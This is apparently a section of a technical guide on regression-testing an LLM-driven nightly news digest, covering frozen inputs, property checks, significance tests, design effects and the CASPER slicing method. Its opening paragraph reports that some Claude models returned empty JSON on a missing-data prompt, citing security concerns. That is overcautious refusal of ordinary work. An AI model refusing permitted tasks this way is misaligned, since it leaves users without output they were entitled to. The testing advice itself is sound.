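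The models differed more on the JSON tasks than on the login and database code. On a prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON because of security concerns. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of metadata. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing items.

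A digest parser that looks for "items" at the top level would miss them inside the extra layer that Opus 4.5 added. An enforced schema would prevent the extra layer but not an empty list of stories, so the digest's record needs to include a reason when the list is empty.

Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. Chishti and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had changed its infrastructure without announcing it. Chance is a simpler explanation, since they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. If each attempt had an 80% chance of passing, a pass followed by a failure would occur 16% of the time even if nothing had changed, so one such case among 25 prompts isn't surprising.

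Chishti and colleagues collected the answers by hand through Claude's website, which doesn't show a fixed version or give control over the settings. A few runs per prompt also can't establish that a model is reliable, since a model that passes only 55% of the time has a 5% chance of passing five runs out of five. The researchers call their study exploratory and leave open how many runs a test needs and where to set its thresholds.

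They propose that owners write down a threshold for each kind of task and hold back a new version until it meets them all. One of their examples is 100% valid JSON, which is reasonable where software enforces the schema. But a 100% rule for content would block good models, because a model that is right 99% of the time has about a one in three chance of failing at least once in 40 runs.

### Testing output that varies

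A regression test for ordinary software can compare the new output with a saved correct copy, character by character. Two good digests of the same news may differ in every sentence, so a digest test has to check properties of the output instead. The test's inputs should stay exactly the same from run to run.

To freeze the inputs, the owner saves everything the model read on several past nights: the articles, the tool results, the saved notes and the date. If rerunning the task on this material gives a different result, changes in the news can't be the cause. The selection should include quiet nights, busy nights, nights with a failed source, and any night when the digest went wrong. Tests on frozen inputs can't detect an expired login or a blocked website, so the live checks are still necessary.

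Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends 50 to 200 test cases, few enough to rerun at every change, and advises keeping them under version control with the prompt. For the digest, each case could have checks such as these:

- All the required sections are present.
- No story appears twice.
- Every link comes from the saved articles.
- A story that the owner marked as essential is included.

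Some checks don't require anyone to decide what the right digest is. For example, if a test shuffles the order of the articles, the stories chosen should overlap with those from an ordinary run about as much as the stories from two ordinary runs overlap with each other.

Changes to the prompt need the same tests as changes to the model. Commey added general-purpose rules to the prompts of two small models. Qwen 2.5 fell from 26 passes out of 30 to nine on a set of questions it had to answer from documents, with citations. But more explicit instructions about the output format improved strict data extraction for both models. An owner who adds a few sensible-looking rules to fix one section of a digest could easily damage another.

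### When a fall in passes is more than chance

Suppose the old model passes 38 of 40 tests and the new one passes 36. A common way to judge the difference is to divide it by its standard error, which gives a value called z:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tests, and p is the pass rate of both groups together. Values above about 1.96 are significant at the usual 5% level.

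| Old model | New model | z |
|---|---|---|
| 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 0.85 |
| 192 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 2.35 |

The fall from 38 to 36 could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable than the formula with so few failures, gives a p-value of 0.68. After 38 passes with the old model, the new one would have to fall to 31 for the difference to be significant. A suite of 40 single runs can therefore detect a serious fault but not a modest decline.

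The fall from 192 to 180 has a p-value of about 0.02, so chance is an unlikely explanation if all 200 trials are independent. They often aren't. An owner may have reached 200 by running 40 saved nights five times each, and five runs on the same night tend to pass or fail together. If the correlation between runs on the same night is ρ, and each night has m runs, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

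design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five runs and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 200 trials then give about as much information as 67 independent ones, and z falls from 2.35 to 1.36 (2.35/√3), which is no longer significant.

This correction is right when each model has its own set of nights. If both models run on the same frozen nights, the owner can compare them night by night, which removes differences in difficulty between nights. The result then depends on where the 12 lost passes are:

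| Where the 12 passes were lost | Nights worse | Nights better | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on each of 12 nights | 12 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Four on each of three nights | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |

The p-values come from a sign test, which gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a result at least this one-sided. In the first case, the new model does slightly worse on many kinds of night, and the owner should expect the same in future. In the second, the drop from five passes to one on each of three nights is good evidence that the model now handles those nights badly, but three nights are too few to estimate well how often similar ones will occur next month. The owner should read the failed digests and look for what the three nights share.

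Testing 200 different nights once each predicts future failures better than testing 40 nights five times each. But a daily digest takes more than six months to produce 200 nights, so repeated runs are often the only way to get more trials. Repeated runs also show which nights give different results with the same model, and a single run on such a night is hard to interpret.

### Results by group

An overall pass rate can stay the same while one kind of night gets much worse. In this invented example, each night has five runs:

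| Kind of night | Runs | Old model passes | New model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 92 | 98 |
| Busy | 60 | 54 | 59 |
| One source failed | 40 | 38 | 27 |
| All | 200 | 184 | 184 |

The new model is better on most nights, but it may, for example, leave out the warning when a source fails. An owner who looked only at the total would see no difference.

Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, form such groups automatically. Their tests are 500 software problems that a coding agent tries to repair. CASPER puts problems in the same group, or slice, if the agent worked on them in a similar way and mostly succeeded or mostly failed. They then looked at two changes of model and two changes of prompt:

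| Change | Solved before | Solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New way of issuing commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The last change raised the overall score by almost 25 points, but a fifth of the slices got worse, some possibly by chance. CASPER forms its slices from the old version's results, so a slice in which every test passed can only stay the same or decline. If a slice has five tests, each with a 95% chance of passing again, there is a 23% chance that at least one will fail even without any change. The whole slice would then count as worse.

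On average, 97% to 98% of the tests in a CASPER slice had the same result, compared with 74% to 84% for two standard clustering methods. CASPER searches for slices with consistent results, so it ought to do well on this measure. A consistent slice is useful because a few of its tests can represent the rest.

To save time, CASPER runs only one to four tests from each slice on the new version and ranks the slices by how likely they are to have got worse. Its ranking beat a random order by 7.7% to 49.5% on a measure of how early the worse slices appear. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Muse and colleagues report only the highest-scoring variant of the method for each change. They also tested it only on software repair, with detailed logs of the agent's steps.

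With 40 saved nights, an owner can run them all and sort them into three or four groups by hand. More groups would bring more false alarms. If the owner compares ten independent groups at the 5% level, at least one has a 40% chance of seeming to have changed when none has.

### When to rerun the suite, and why it ages

The suite should run before any change to the model, prompt, schema, parser or tools. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a new model version or updated documents can alter behaviour without any change to the application's code, so running the tests only after code changes would miss some problems. An alarm from a tracker or a provider's notice of a fault is also a good reason to run the suite.

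Running the regression tests regularly, perhaps once a week, can catch unannounced changes, but it will also raise false alarms. A weekly test at the 5% significance level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Repeating the tests before acting on an alarm rules out most of the false ones.

The owner should compare two versions by running both on the same day, before the old one shuts down, because results saved months ago may come from different hardware or software.

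Frozen inputs become less useful over time. The owner adds new sources, websites change their layout, and articles get longer, so the saved nights look less like the current ones. A newer model may also have learned about the saved news in training. It could then do better on those nights than on tonight's, or add facts that nobody knew at the time. An owner who keeps adjusting the prompt until all 40 nights pass may end up with one that works only on those nights.

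Commey suggests running the same checks on live output and comparing the results with the suite's. If the suite still passes 96% of the time but only 21 of the last 30 live digests pass, either the saved nights no longer represent current ones or something outside the model, such as a source, has failed. Rerunning the failed nights from their saved inputs helps distinguish the two. If the digests fail again, the suite lacks nights of that kind.

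The owner can then add those nights and retire some of the oldest. It is best to do this a few nights at a time and run the current model on the new ones before changing anything else. Otherwise, if the pass rate falls, the owner can't tell whether harder nights or a worse model caused it.
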